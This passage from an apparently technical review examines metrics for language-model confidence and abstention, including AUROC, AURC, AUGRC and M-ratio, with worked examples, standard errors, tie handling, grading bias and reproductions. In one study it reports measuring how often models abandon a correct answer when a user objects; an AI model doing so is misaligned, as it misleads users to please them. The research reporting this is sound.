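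Ye and colleagues explain that AUROC summarises the whole ranking, while the partial PRR depends only on the most uncertain outputs. A system that withholds at most 30 percent of calls never uses the order of the most confident 70 percent, but AURC gives most of its weight to that part of the ranking.

Scoring by the least likely token shows the same effect more clearly. It has a worse AUROC and a much worse PRR at 30 percent than semantic entropy grouped by content, but a better normalized AURC. Semantic entropy seems to be good at finding suspicious calls but poor at ordering the rest. This is probably because models assign very high probability to most tokens in a function call. The average was 0.97, compared with 0.71 on a set of ordinary questions. All ten samples therefore often have the same content, so many confident calls tie at an entropy of zero.

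The change of order between semantic entropy and full likelihood is somewhat uncertain, because the gap of 0.03 at 30 percent is smaller than the typical standard error for a single model, about 0.05. Semantic entropy led on all eight sets of requests that the available functions could serve, but these sets overlap, so the eight results are not independent. On two further sets, which included requests that no available function could serve, likelihood led at 30 percent too.

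The AUROC order is no more certain. Across the eight models, the median AUROC difference on the combined set was 0.021, with a p-value of 0.31 in a paired test. When Ye and colleagues sampled more varied function calls, or sampled 30 instead of ten, the AUROC of semantic entropy matched or slightly exceeded that of the full likelihood score on the sets with requests that the functions could serve.

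The disagreement also doesn't change which score is best. The score that counts only meaningful tokens, excluding those required by the syntax, gave the best result in every column. On the task with several functions and several calls, withholding the 30 percent of calls ranked least confident by this score raised accuracy from 79 to 86 percent.

### How often the order changed

The next table counts every pair of models or scores in these three studies that can be compared. Phalod's five models form ten pairs, and each pair is compared on two sets of questions with four versions of the score, which makes 80 comparisons. The function-calling row covers ten scores on the combined set of requests. A tie on either metric does not count as a reversal.

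| What differs within the pair | Metrics compared | Pairs | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (five small models) | AUROC and AURC | 80 | 9 |
| Model (four OpenAI models that made errors) | AUROC and AUGRC | 6 | 0 or 1 |
| Score only (self-verification or average likelihood) | AUROC and AURC | 20 | 1 |
| Score only (function calls) | AUROC and normalized AURC | 45 | 6 |
| Score and answers (self-verification or total likelihood) | AUROC and AURC | 20 | 7 |

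In all nine reversals between the small models, the more accurate model has the better AURC and AUGRC. Seven of the nine occur with the average-likelihood score, where the AUROCs are close together. All six reversals in function calling are between a form of semantic entropy and a score that does not group samples, which fits the explanation based on tied calls.

These counts are not an estimate of how often the metrics disagree in general. The studies are in the table because they published the necessary figures, and many of the pairs share the same few models and questions. Most of the models are small, and none of the tests involves long answers.

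Models trained to abstain are missing as well. For example, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, 2026) trained models to decide before answering whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. They graded these decisions mainly with macro-F1, which works on yes-or-no choices and needs no confidence score.

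## How far can few errors, ties and grading mistakes change the order?

In Nazzal's medical study, gpt-4.1-mini's AUROC of 0.786 was computed from 108 answers, only four of which were wrong. AUROC is the average, over the wrong answers, of the share of right answers ranked above each one, so here it averages only four numbers. Moving one error from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower the AUROC by 0.25. More questions would make the estimate more reliable mainly by adding errors.

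### The standard error of AUROC

Hanley and McNeil's 1982 paper also has a formula for the standard error. For an AUROC of *A*,

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{A(1-A)+(n_W-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_R-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_W\,n_R}$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random wrong answers both rank below one random right answer, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one wrong answer ranks below two right ones. If the scores have exponential distributions, $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$.

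For gpt-4.1-mini, $Q_1$ is 0.647 and $Q_2$ is 0.692, so

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.168+0.089+7.625}{4\times104}}\approx0.138$$

Nearly all of this comes from the last term. When there are many right answers, that term is close to $(Q_2-A^2)/n_W$, so it depends on the number of wrong answers but not the number of right ones.

Two standard errors above and below an AUROC of 0.786 give a range from 0.51 to 1.06. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a normal approximation is a poor fit with only four wrong answers. The formula also treats right and wrong answers differently, and swapping their roles gives a standard error of 0.091. Both standard errors are larger than the 0.087 gap between gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1-nano in Nazzal's model comparison.

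The next table applies the formula to a test of 1,000 questions with an AUROC of 0.80.

| Wrong answers | Base accuracy | Standard error of AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 0.014 |
| 200 | 80% | 0.020 |
| 50 | 95% | 0.038 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.085 |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0.119 |

As models improve, the same test therefore measures their AUROC less precisely. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC only when a model has at least five right and five wrong answers. This excludes GPT-6 Luna, which made four errors on 172 examination questions. Even above the minimum, the figures are rough. Clef, a model that returns a probability for each option without writing text, had an AUROC of 0.851 on the questions in Spanish, with 14 errors, and 0.789 in English, with 12. The formula gives standard errors of about 0.07 and 0.08.

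Weak models give fewer right answers than wrong ones. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested two small models on 200 trivia questions, of which they got only 12 and 5 right. With so few right answers, the 95 percent intervals for AUROC were between 0.13 and 0.36 wide. On the better model, a simple score based on word sequences had an AUROC of 0.836 and semantic entropy had 0.691, but their intervals overlapped.

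### Confident errors and the precision of AURC

When errors are rare, one confident mistake can dominate AURC. Suppose a model makes four errors in 108 answers and ranks all four last, giving an AURC of 0.0009. If one of those errors moves to first place, AURC rises to 0.049, which is worse than the 0.037 expected from random ordering, while AUROC falls only from 1 to 0.75.

*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) may contain a real example of models making different numbers of confident errors despite equal AUROCs. Clef and another model, Mercury Decide, both had an AUROC of 0.865, but among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, Clef was wrong 3.4 percent of the time and Mercury Decide 7.4 percent. However, Mercury Decide gave 1,042 answers a probability that high and Clef only 832, so the gap does not come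 from ordering alone.

The AURC of a test also estimates the AURC on all the questions a model might face. In that larger population, the weight of an error depends on the share of answers with higher confidence, but a test gives only the error's rank among *n* answers. Zhou and colleagues proved that the resulting weights are generally biased. On average, they are too high for the least confident answers and too low for the most confident ones. A good confidence score puts most errors among the least confident answers, where the weights tend to be too high. This is why a perfect ordering of Model P's answers had a higher AURC than the large-test formula gives.

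The estimated weights in AURC are least precise for the most confident answers. On a test of 1,000 questions, Zhou and colleagues' formula gives a typical error of about 0.03 in the weight of an answer in the middle of the confidence ranking and 1.28 in the weight of the most confident answer. The error for the top answer hardly changes on a larger test, but that answer becomes a smaller share of the total, so AURC still converges.

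Zhou and colleagues proved that the estimation error shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 questions reduces this bound about sevenfold, while the standard error of an ordinary average falls tenfold. Their abstract prints a much faster rate, $\sqrt{\ln(n)}/n$, but the proof and conclusion support the slower one.

### Ties

When a model states its confidence in words or percentages, it often repeats a few values. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) found that one such score took only four distinct values on images of colorectal tissue, and more than 91 percent of the answers were tied.

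AUROC counts each tied pair as half, but the usual AURC formula requires a complete ordering. If a program leaves tied answers in file order, AURC depends on that order.

Suppose Model P states a confidence of 90 for its first five answers, one of them wrong, and 70 for the other five, three of them wrong. Its AUROC is 17/24, or 0.708. Its AURC depends on the treatment of ties:

| Order within each tied group | AURC |
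|---|---|
| Right answers first | 0.149 |
| Average over random orders | 0.271 |
| Whole group accepted at once | 0.300 |
| Wrong answers first | 0.439 |

The average over random orders needs no simulation. *ShiftGuard* (2026) gives the formula for a tied group of *g* answers with *b* errors that follows *t* answers with *a* errors. After the system accepts *j* answers from the group, the expected selective risk is

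$$\frac{a+jb/g}{t+j}$$

This average describes a system that randomly chooses which answers to accept among those scoring exactly at the threshold, as the optimal rule of Franc and colleagues allows. A system that must treat equal scores alike can reach only the coverages where a group of tied answers ends, so accepting each group whole describes it better.

*Elicitation format* also measured the effect of tie-breaking by comparing a score with itself under two independent random tie-breaks, so any difference between the two results comes from the tie-break alone. Neither the number of distinct score values nor the share of tied answers predicted the size of this difference.

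### A reproduction that depended on ties and coverage

Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, tried to reproduce a method that Zhao had published earlier that year. At each step of a model's written reasoning, the method samples five short continuations and computes the entropy of their final answers, which measures how much they disagree. It then flags the reasoning if the entropy never rises by more than a small tolerance from one step to the next. Zhao reported that this flag predicts correctness, but the total fall in entropy does not.

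Cochran preregistered the analysis plan and ran four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 sets of mathematics problems. On Qwen2.5-7B, the model Zhao had used, flagged chains of reasoning were still more accurate than the others, by 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500.

In one planned test, Cochran checked whether a trained filter had lower selective risk than the flag at the same coverage. The code accepted every chain above a cut-off, but one of the filter's two inputs could take only six values, so large groups of tied chains were accepted together. On GSM8K, the filter covered 87.3 percent of Qwen's chains instead of the intended 59.3 percent, and the result was inconclusive. Cochran then accepted exactly the planned number of chains, breaking ties at random and averaging over 100 draws. With this rule, the filter's selective risk was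 lower than the flag's by 1.4 points on GSM8K (95 percent interval 0.3 to 2.8) and 15.5 points on MATH-500 (2.7 to 31.3). Cochran chose the rule after seeing the faulty comparison, but the rule does not use the grades.

Cochran's replication did not support Zhao's claim that the flag beats simpler scores. Final-step entropy had a better AUROC than the flag in all eight combinations of model and test. Zhao reported AURC without giving its coverage range, so Cochran computed it over the full curve and again up to 73.7 percent coverage, the share of chains that passed the flag in Zhao's pilot. Cochran averaged both versions over 50 random tie-breaks. Final-step entropy had the better AURC in seven of the eight combinations over the full curve and in six over the truncated one.

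| Model and test | AUROC, flag / entropy | Full AURC, flag / entropy | Truncated AURC, flag / entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.591 / 0.606 | 0.123 / 0.127 | 0.114 / 0.127 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.667 / 0.728 | 0.131 / 0.126 | 0.110 / 0.119 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 0.589 / 0.612 | 0.483 / 0.474 | 0.473 / 0.467 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 0.569 / 0.771 | 0.417 / 0.330 | 0.392 / 0.296 |

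For Llama on GSM8K, which score has the better AURC depends on the coverage range. The full and truncated areas together imply that, above 73.7 percent coverage, average selective risk was about 19 percent with the flag and 15 percent with final entropy. Truncation removes this range, where entropy has its advantage. The flag has only two values, so it cannot order the chains that fail it.

It is unclear from Zhao's figures whether the original AURC used the full curve or the truncated one. Zhao gave 0.068 for a perfect ordering at 63 percent accuracy, but the value should be about 0.079 over the full curve and, by Cochran's calculation, about 0.01 over the truncated one.

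Cochran only partly reproduced the other half of Zhao's claim. The total fall in entropy was almost uncorrelated with correctness in two of the eight combinations, including the one closest to Zhao's test, but the correlation was 0.41 for Qwen on MATH-500. Zhao also reported that the first two changes in entropy recover 76 percent of the accuracy gap, whereas Cochran found that they recover 50 percent for Qwen on GSM8K and 22 percent on MATH-500.

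Some of final entropy's advantage may come from the grading. Cochran graded the majority answer among the last five samples and computed final entropy from the same five. For 100 MATH-500 problems, Cochran also graded the answer in the original chain of reasoning. Grading that answer instead lowered final entropy's AUROC from 0.772 to 0.698 and left the flag's at 0.541.

### When the grader and the score share a bias

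*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem as it arises with answer length. The study tested eight confidence scores on four models and four question sets, and graded the answers with seven automatic methods. Four people also graded each of 450 answers.

A common automatic grader, ROUGE-L F1, measures word overlap with a reference answer and penalises extra words. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris", the score is 0.29. Several studies count an answer as right only if it scores above 0.5, so they would mark this one wrong. At that cut-off, the grader agreed with people no more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A language model used as a judge reached 0.80 to 0.85, about as high as the agreement between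 people.

Long answers also tend to get low confidence when the score is the probability of the whole answer, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1. Santilli and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.9 between this score and length. Length had a correlation of −0.7 with ROUGE-L grades at a cut-off of 0.1, and almost none with grades from a language-model judge. When used as a confidence score, length alone was competitive under the word-overlap graders but came last under the language-model judges.

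If grading mistakes are unrelated to the confidence score, they pull AUROC towards 0.5 but preserve the expected order of the scores. Let *p* be the share of answers graded right that really are right, and *q* the share graded wrong that really are wrong. Santilli and colleagues' formula simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC}=0.5+(p+q-1)(\text{AUROC}-0.5)$$

Suppose 90% of the answers graded correct are actually correct, and 90% of those graded wrong are actually wrong. If the grading mistakes are unrelated to the models' confidence scores, AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.75 become 0.74 and 0.70, so the gap shrinks but the order stays the same. Mistakes that depend on something the confidence score also uses, such as answer length, can change the order by raising one AUROC and lowering another.

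The same bias would distort AURC. Suppose two scores rank the same ten answers, eight right and two wrong, and a grader rejects both wrong answers but also two right ones for being long. One score is sensitive to length and ranks the real errors fourth and eighth and the two long answers last. The other ranks the real errors seventh and ninth and the long answers second and fifth.

| Score | AUROC, correct grades | AUROC, biased grades | AURC, correct grades | AURC, biased grades |
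|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-sensitive | 0.563 | 0.875 | 0.143 | 0.174 |
| Not length-sensitive | 0.813 | 0.542 | 0.069 | 0.346 |

Both metrics now rank the worse score higher. AURC can also put two models in the wrong order when grading mistakes are unrelated to confidence, if the grader makes them more often for one model than the other. If it rejects 5 percent of one model's right answers because they are long, and 1 percent of the other's, true AURCs of 0.02 and 0.04 would become about 0.07 and 0.05.

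A language-model judge reduces the length bias but can share other biases with a confidence score, especially if the same model produces both the grades and the scores. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human grades before using it on a new task.

### What a comparison should report

A comparison should report how many answers each model got right and wrong, and a confidence interval for the difference between models or scores. The intervals for individual systems can overlap even when the difference is clear, because all the systems face the same easy and hard questions. A paired bootstrap allows for this by drawing questions at random with replacement, recomputing the metric for every system on the same draw, and recording the differences. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) did this 2,000 times for both AUROC and AURC.

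AUROC is undefined for a bootstrap resample with no errors, and Phalod discarded such resamples. With four errors in 108 answers, about 1.7 percent of resamples would contain no errors. The rest would draw all their errors from the same four, so bootstrapping cannot make up for a test with too few errors.

Every reported AURC should be accompanied by the tie rule, the coverage range and the method of calculating the area. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines from coverage 1/*n* to 1, then divides the area under them by the width of that range. For the original Model P, this gives 0.187, or 0.169 without the division. Taking the mean of its ten selective risks instead gives 0.189.

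## Does either number show that a model knows its limits?

The claim that a language model knows its limits can have different meanings, each of which needs its own measure. It may mean that the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, that its confidence reflects all the information behind its answers, or that the model makes few errors when it can abstain.

| Meaning | Measure | What else affects the measure |
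|---|---|---|
| Confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones | AUROC | Ability at the task, mix of questions |
| Confidence uses all the information behind the answer | M-ratio | Noise when ability is low, possibly ability itself |
| The model makes few errors when it can abstain | AURC, AUGRC, or selective risk at one threshold | Base accuracy, mix of questions |

A model can know its limits in one sense but not in another. Model Q has a perfect AUROC but gets seven of its ten questions wrong. A model that is right 99 percent of the time and gives every answer the same confidence has an expected AURC of 0.01, but its confidence can't be used to tell its wrong answers from its right ones.

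M-ratio comes from psychology, where researchers found that AUROC can depend on how good someone is at the task as well as how well they judge their own answers. Copying a model's wrong answers adds errors without changing AUROC, but making the model better at the task usually changes how its scores are distributed. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applies the argument to language models. A model uses the same evidence to choose an answer and to judge it, so better evidence can raise its AUROC without making it any better at judging itself.

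### How ability raises AUROC

Signal detection theory makes this argument precise for tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. It treats the evidence from each sentence as a single number *x*. For both kinds of sentence, *x* is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but its average is higher for positive sentences. The distance between the two averages, called *d'*, measures ability at the task.

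Researchers estimate *d'* from the answers alone:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A model with a hit rate of 84 percent and a false-alarm rate of 16 percent has *z* values of about 1 and −1, so its *d'* is about 2.

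An ideal observer with no bias towards either answer puts its cut-off halfway between the two averages. It answers "positive" when *x* is above the cut-off and "negative" when it is below. The further *x* is from the cut-off, the more likely the answer is to be right. At a distance of *u*, the probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d'u}}$$

With a *d'* of 2, an answer at a distance of 0.1 is right 55 percent of the time, and one at a distance of 1.5 is right 95 percent of the time. An observer that uses this distance as its confidence score uses all the information it has, so no other score based on *x* could rank its answers better.

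The AUROC of this ideal observer depends only on *d'*. If Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value, accuracy is *p* = Φ(*d'*/2), and comparing all pairs of right and wrong answers gives

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})-p}{2p(1-p)}$$

| *d'* | Accuracy | Average distance from the cut-off, right answers | Average distance from the cut-off, wrong answers | AUROC |
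|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 1.01 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 93% | 1.64 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

All three observers judge their answers as well as their evidence allows. AUROC rises from 0.66 to 0.90 because better evidence moves right answers away from the cut-off and leaves the few remaining errors close to it. An observer with a *d'* of 1 and no further information therefore could not reach an AUROC of 0.70, which would be a poor result for an observer with a *d'* of 3.

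### From d' to M-ratio

Meta-*d'* reverses this calculation. It is the *d'* that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that a person or model actually gave. Dividing it by the actual *d'* gives M-ratio:

$$\text{M-ratio}=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

Suppose a model has a *d'* of 2 and an AUROC of 0.70. An ideal observer would reach that AUROC with a *d'* of about 1.26, which is therefore the model's meta-*d'*, and its M-ratio is 0.63. An ideal observer with a *d'* of 1 has a lower AUROC, 0.66, but an M-ratio of 1. In practice, researchers fit meta-*d'* to the counts of each confidence rating instead of working back from AUROC, so they can account for a bias towards one answer and for where a model switches between ratings.

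An M-ratio below 1 means the confidence rating does not reflect some of the information used to answer. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) adds that a value above 1 means the confidence rating reflects information that the answer did not use. This could happen when a person notices a slip just after answering.

### Three models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean measured AUROC and M-ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three tasks. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative (task A), whether it came from speech or writing (task B), and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it (task C). Each prompt contained one sentence and asked for an answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in task A and 10,000 each in tasks B and C.

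The last column below is calculated from the formula for an ideal observer with the same *d'*.

| Task and model | *d'* | M-ratio | AUROC | AUROC of an ideal observer (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| A, DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| A, Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| B, GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| B, DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
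| B, Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C, GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C, DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| C, Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

DeepSeek on task A and Mistral on task C have the same M-ratio to two decimal places, but their AUROCs are 0.80 and 0.55. DeepSeek's confidence is therefore useful to someone who wants to filter these particular answers, and Mistral's is nearly useless. By M-ratio, though, the two models make equally good use of the information they have.

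The nine rows form 36 pairs, and AUROC and M-ratio order nine of those pairs differently. Only one of the nine compares two models on the same task. On task A, GPT-5 has the higher AUROC and Mistral the higher M-ratio, but the difference in M-ratio is not statistically significant. The other eight pairs compare results from different tasks. Servajean and Servajean highlight one of them, DeepSeek on task A and Mistral on task B, where the differences in AUROC and M-ratio are both significant and point in opposite directions. The contrast is even larger between DeepSeek on task A and GPT-5 on task B. This evidence suggests that AUROC is a reasonable guide for comparing models on one two-choice task but a poor one for comparing a model's self-knowledge across tasks.

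Across the nine rows, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with *d'*. Servajean and Servajean attribute this to the effect of ability on AUROC, but the rating scale probably contributed too. The models used the full five-point scale only on task A. On task C, Mistral used essentially two of the five ratings, so in most pairs of one right and one wrong answer, both must have had the same rating, which pulls AUROC towards 0.5. An ideal observer with Mistral's meta-*d'* on that task and a finely graded score would have an AUROC of 0.64, well above Mistral's actual 0.55.

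M-ratio may not be fully independent of ability either. Servajean and Servajean cite several studies since 2021 that challenge the long-held view that the two are independent. In their own results, the rank correlation between M-ratio and *d'* is 0.45, but with only nine values this estimate is too uncertain to show whether M-ratio depends on ability. They also cite a 2025 comparison of measures by the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev. He proposed dividing the observed AUROC by the one that signal detection theory predicts, but concluded that M-ratio remains a good default.

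### Open-ended questions

M-ratio requires a choice between two options, but most questions people ask a language model have more than two possible answers. A model that writes "Paris" has not chosen between two options, so there is no *d'* for its answer. An analyst can treat "right" and "wrong" as the two options, but then *d'* and meta-*d'* both come from the same table of correctness and confidence. Their ratio is close to 1 by construction, and any departure from 1 reflects whether right or wrong answers have more variable confidence scores. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) first applied M-ratio to trivia questions and then abandoned it. In its data, the M-ratios from such a fit had a rank correlation of 0.95 with a measure of that difference in variability.

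The current (July 2026) version of the study replaces M-ratio with an information measure. It calculates how much a model's confidence reduces uncertainty about whether an answer is right, as a share of the total uncertainty. The value is 0 if confidence gives no information about whether the answer is right and 1 if it removes all the uncertainty. Cacioli tested four open models on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA, using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence score.

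| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Share of uncertainty removed | AUGRC (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.478 | 0.847 | 0.300 | 0.174 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.584 | 0.833 | 0.263 | 0.127 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.560 | 0.792 | 0.206 | 0.148 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 0.627 | 0.760 | 0.151 | 0.126 |

The information measure ranks the models in the same order as AUROC, both here and on a second set of questions. This is unsurprising, because it divides by the uncertainty about correctness rather than by the information available to the model. It therefore measures nearly the same thing as AUROC and does not show whether a model used everything it knew.

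Llama-3-8B-Base comes first on AUROC and last on AUGRC. When each model answers only the half of the questions it is most confident about, the base model's accuracy rises from 47.8 to 74.0 percent, the largest gain of the four. Gemma-2 gains the least but reaches 80.1 percent, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct reaches 82.8 percent. So although the base model's confidence best separates its right answers from its wrong ones, it still makes more errors than these two when all three can abstain.

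Accuracy limits how much a model can gain, though Cacioli argues that differences in accuracy do not drive these gains, because each gain compares a model with itself. With a perfect ordering, the base model could have gained 47.8 points at half coverage and Gemma-2 only 37.3. Llama-3-8B-Instruct achieved the largest share of its possible gain, 59 percent, compared with 55 percent for the base model and 47 percent for Gemma-2.

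The order of the models also changed when Cacioli corrected the grading. The original program often marked a right answer wrong when it appeared inside a longer sentence, and Mistral wrote the longest answers. After the correction, Mistral's accuracy rose from 0.427 to 0.560, and its AUROC fell from 0.855, the highest of the four, to 0.792, the third highest. Earlier versions claimed that the least accurate models had the most informative confidence. The evidence for this is now weaker, because the rank correlation between accuracy and the informativeness of confidence went from −1 to −0.8 on TriviaQA and is 0 on the second set of questions. The new grading still makes mistakes, since people checked a sample of the answers it rejects and judged 18.4 percent of them to be right.

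In another test, Cacioli raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. Accuracy fell for all four models, but for three of them the information measure barely changed between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. So accuracy can fall without making confidence less informative, at least when the fall comes from added randomness and not from weaker evidence.

*Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, an earlier paper by the same researcher (Cacioli, 2026), shows what can go wrong when M-ratio is applied to open-ended questions. Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory. Cacioli tested a compressed version and a 16-bit version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 3,000 trivia questions, then calculated both measures for four subjects.

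| Subject | M-ratio, compressed | M-ratio, 16-bit | AUROC, compressed | AUROC, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.606 | 1.542 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.615 | 0.470 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 1.210 | 0.798 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 1.352 | 1.436 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

Arts moved from the lowest M-ratio to the highest, while the AUROC ranking did not change. Cacioli gives the rank correlation between the two sets of M-ratios as 0.00, but it is −0.20 when calculated from the published values. With only four subjects, this discrepancy is unimportant.

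This led to a failed experiment. Cacioli trained the model to be more confident in its right answers on science, the subject with the lowest M-ratio in an earlier compressed test. He then evaluated the model in the 16-bit format, where science already had a high M-ratio. The training doubled the average gap in log-probability between right and wrong science answers, from 0.076 to 0.152, but did not raise meta-*d'*. This is possible because the average gap between two groups of scores can grow without reducing their overlap.

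These results are a good reason not to use M-ratio on trivia questions, but they are weak evidence about its reliability on the two-choice tasks it was designed for. Several of the *d'* values were below 0.5, and because *d'* is the denominator of M-ratio, a small error in a value that low changes the ratio a great deal. By Cacioli's own later argument, the *d'* in this study did not measure ability to answer the questions.

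### Easy and impossible questions

AUROC also depends on which questions a test contains. Suppose a model answers 100 questions of medium difficulty, gets 50 right, and has an AUROC of 0.60. A researcher then adds 50 very easy questions, which the model answers correctly with high confidence, and 50 impossible ones, which it gets wrong with low confidence. Accuracy is still 50 percent, but there are now 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers instead of 2,500. All 7,500 new pairs are in the correct order, so

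$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{0.60\times2{,}500+7{,}500}{10{,}000}=0.90$$

The model is no better at judging its answers to the original questions. Even if its confidence on those had been random, its AUROC on the longer test would be 0.875. Any model that can distinguish easy questions from impossible ones gets this increase. The model's AUGRC also improves, from 0.225 to 0.150, because the added errors are all at the bottom of its ranking.

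Adjusting for accuracy would not remove this effect, because accuracy did not change. M-ratio is also poorly suited to such a test, because the basic model behind it gives every question the same *d'*. Researchers can limit the problem by comparing models on the same questions and by reporting AUROC separately for questions of similar difficulty.

In Cacioli's trivia results, Gemma-2's confidence removed 27.5 percent of the uncertainty about whether its answers were correct for questions on popular culture and entertainment, but only 7.9 percent for science and technology. All four models did worst on science and technology by this measure, so a test with more science questions would make each of them look less aware of its errors.

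The same caution applies to comparisons with people. Galil and colleagues point out that AUROC is closely related to gamma, a rank correlation that psychologists have used for decades to measure how well people's confidence follows their accuracy:

$$\gamma=2\times\text{AUROC}-1$$

A gamma of 0.5 would then correspond to an AUROC of 0.75. But the formula holds only when there are no ties, because gamma leaves out tied pairs and AUROC counts them as half. In the earlier example, Model P states only two levels of confidence and has an AUROC of 0.708. The formula would convert this to a gamma of 0.42, but the actual gamma is 0.71, since 12 of the 14 untied pairs are in the correct order. Human ratings often have many ties, so converting a published gamma with this formula can make people appear much better at judging their answers than an AUROC calculated directly from their ratings would.

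Even after a correct conversion, human and model scores are not comparable if the two answered different questions or had different abilities. A model with a *d'* of 2 can have a higher AUROC than a person with a *d'* of 1 just because it is better at the task. A fair comparison needs the same questions and the same rating scale, plus an adjustment for ability, such as M-ratio, where the task allows one.

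### Is the signal about the model itself?

A model can recognise a hard question without knowing anything about itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) notes that people sometimes report low confidence because a question looks difficult, whether or not they know the answer. This improves the match between their confidence and accuracy, even though they are judging the question rather than their own knowledge.

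Outside predictors can measure how much of the signal comes from the question. The baseline assessors in the benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues are trained on a language model's past successes and failures on other questions, without access to its answers or internal activity. In earlier work that Pacchiardi and colleagues review, an assessor predicted performance on more than 100 tasks better than the tested models' own confidence did. Smaller language models have also predicted the performance of larger ones on some tasks.

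An AUROC above 0.5 does not show that a model has special access to its own knowledge if an outside predictor can anticipate the model's errors from the questions alone. A more informative test compares the model's confidence with the best outside predictor on the same answers. If the model's confidence has an AUROC of 0.80, it adds little when the outside predictor reaches 0.79, but a good deal when the predictor reaches only 0.60. The source of the signal does not matter for selective prediction, because if the two scores rank the answers equally well, a threshold on either would withhold about as many errors.

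In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made this kind of comparison for models' descriptions of their own behaviour. They measured how often 12 model configurations behaved in certain ways under different conditions, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objected. They then asked each model to predict its own rates and compared the predictions with controls, including answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general".

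| Prediction, with the exact test questions shown | Correlation with actual behaviour, all nine tests | Correlation on the capability test |
|---|---|---|
| The model about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model about AI agents in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 | 0.62 |

Models predicted their own behaviour no better when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The average of other models' predictions about themselves was a better guide to a model's behaviour than its own prediction. The average of the other models' measured results, which required no self-report, had a correlation of 0.83 on the capability test. Larger models were better at predicting AI behaviour in general, but showed no detectable gain in knowledge specific to themselves.

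Of the nine tests, the capability test comes closest to measuring whether a model knows its errors, but it also had the least model-specific variation to detect. Different models largely find the same subjects hard, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 percent of the reliable variation was specific to one model. They also asked models to predict rates over whole groups of questions. Confidence in a single answer can draw on how the model produced that answer, for example on its token probabilities, so it could contain information specific to that model that the group predictions lack.

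Park and colleagues tested models' self-knowledge on individual facts. They asked each model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, whether it knew the answer, so that it could not just approve an answer it had just written. They then applied the *d'* formula to the yes-or-no replies, counting a "yes" as a hit if the model answered the trivia question correctly and as a false alarm if it answered wrongly. The resulting measure, type-2 *d'*, is different from meta-*d'* and does not adjust for the model's ability at the task.

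| Model | Accuracy | Type-2 *d'* | Said "yes" to questions it got wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 0.94 | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 0.68 | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 0.95 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.7% | 0.29 | 15% |
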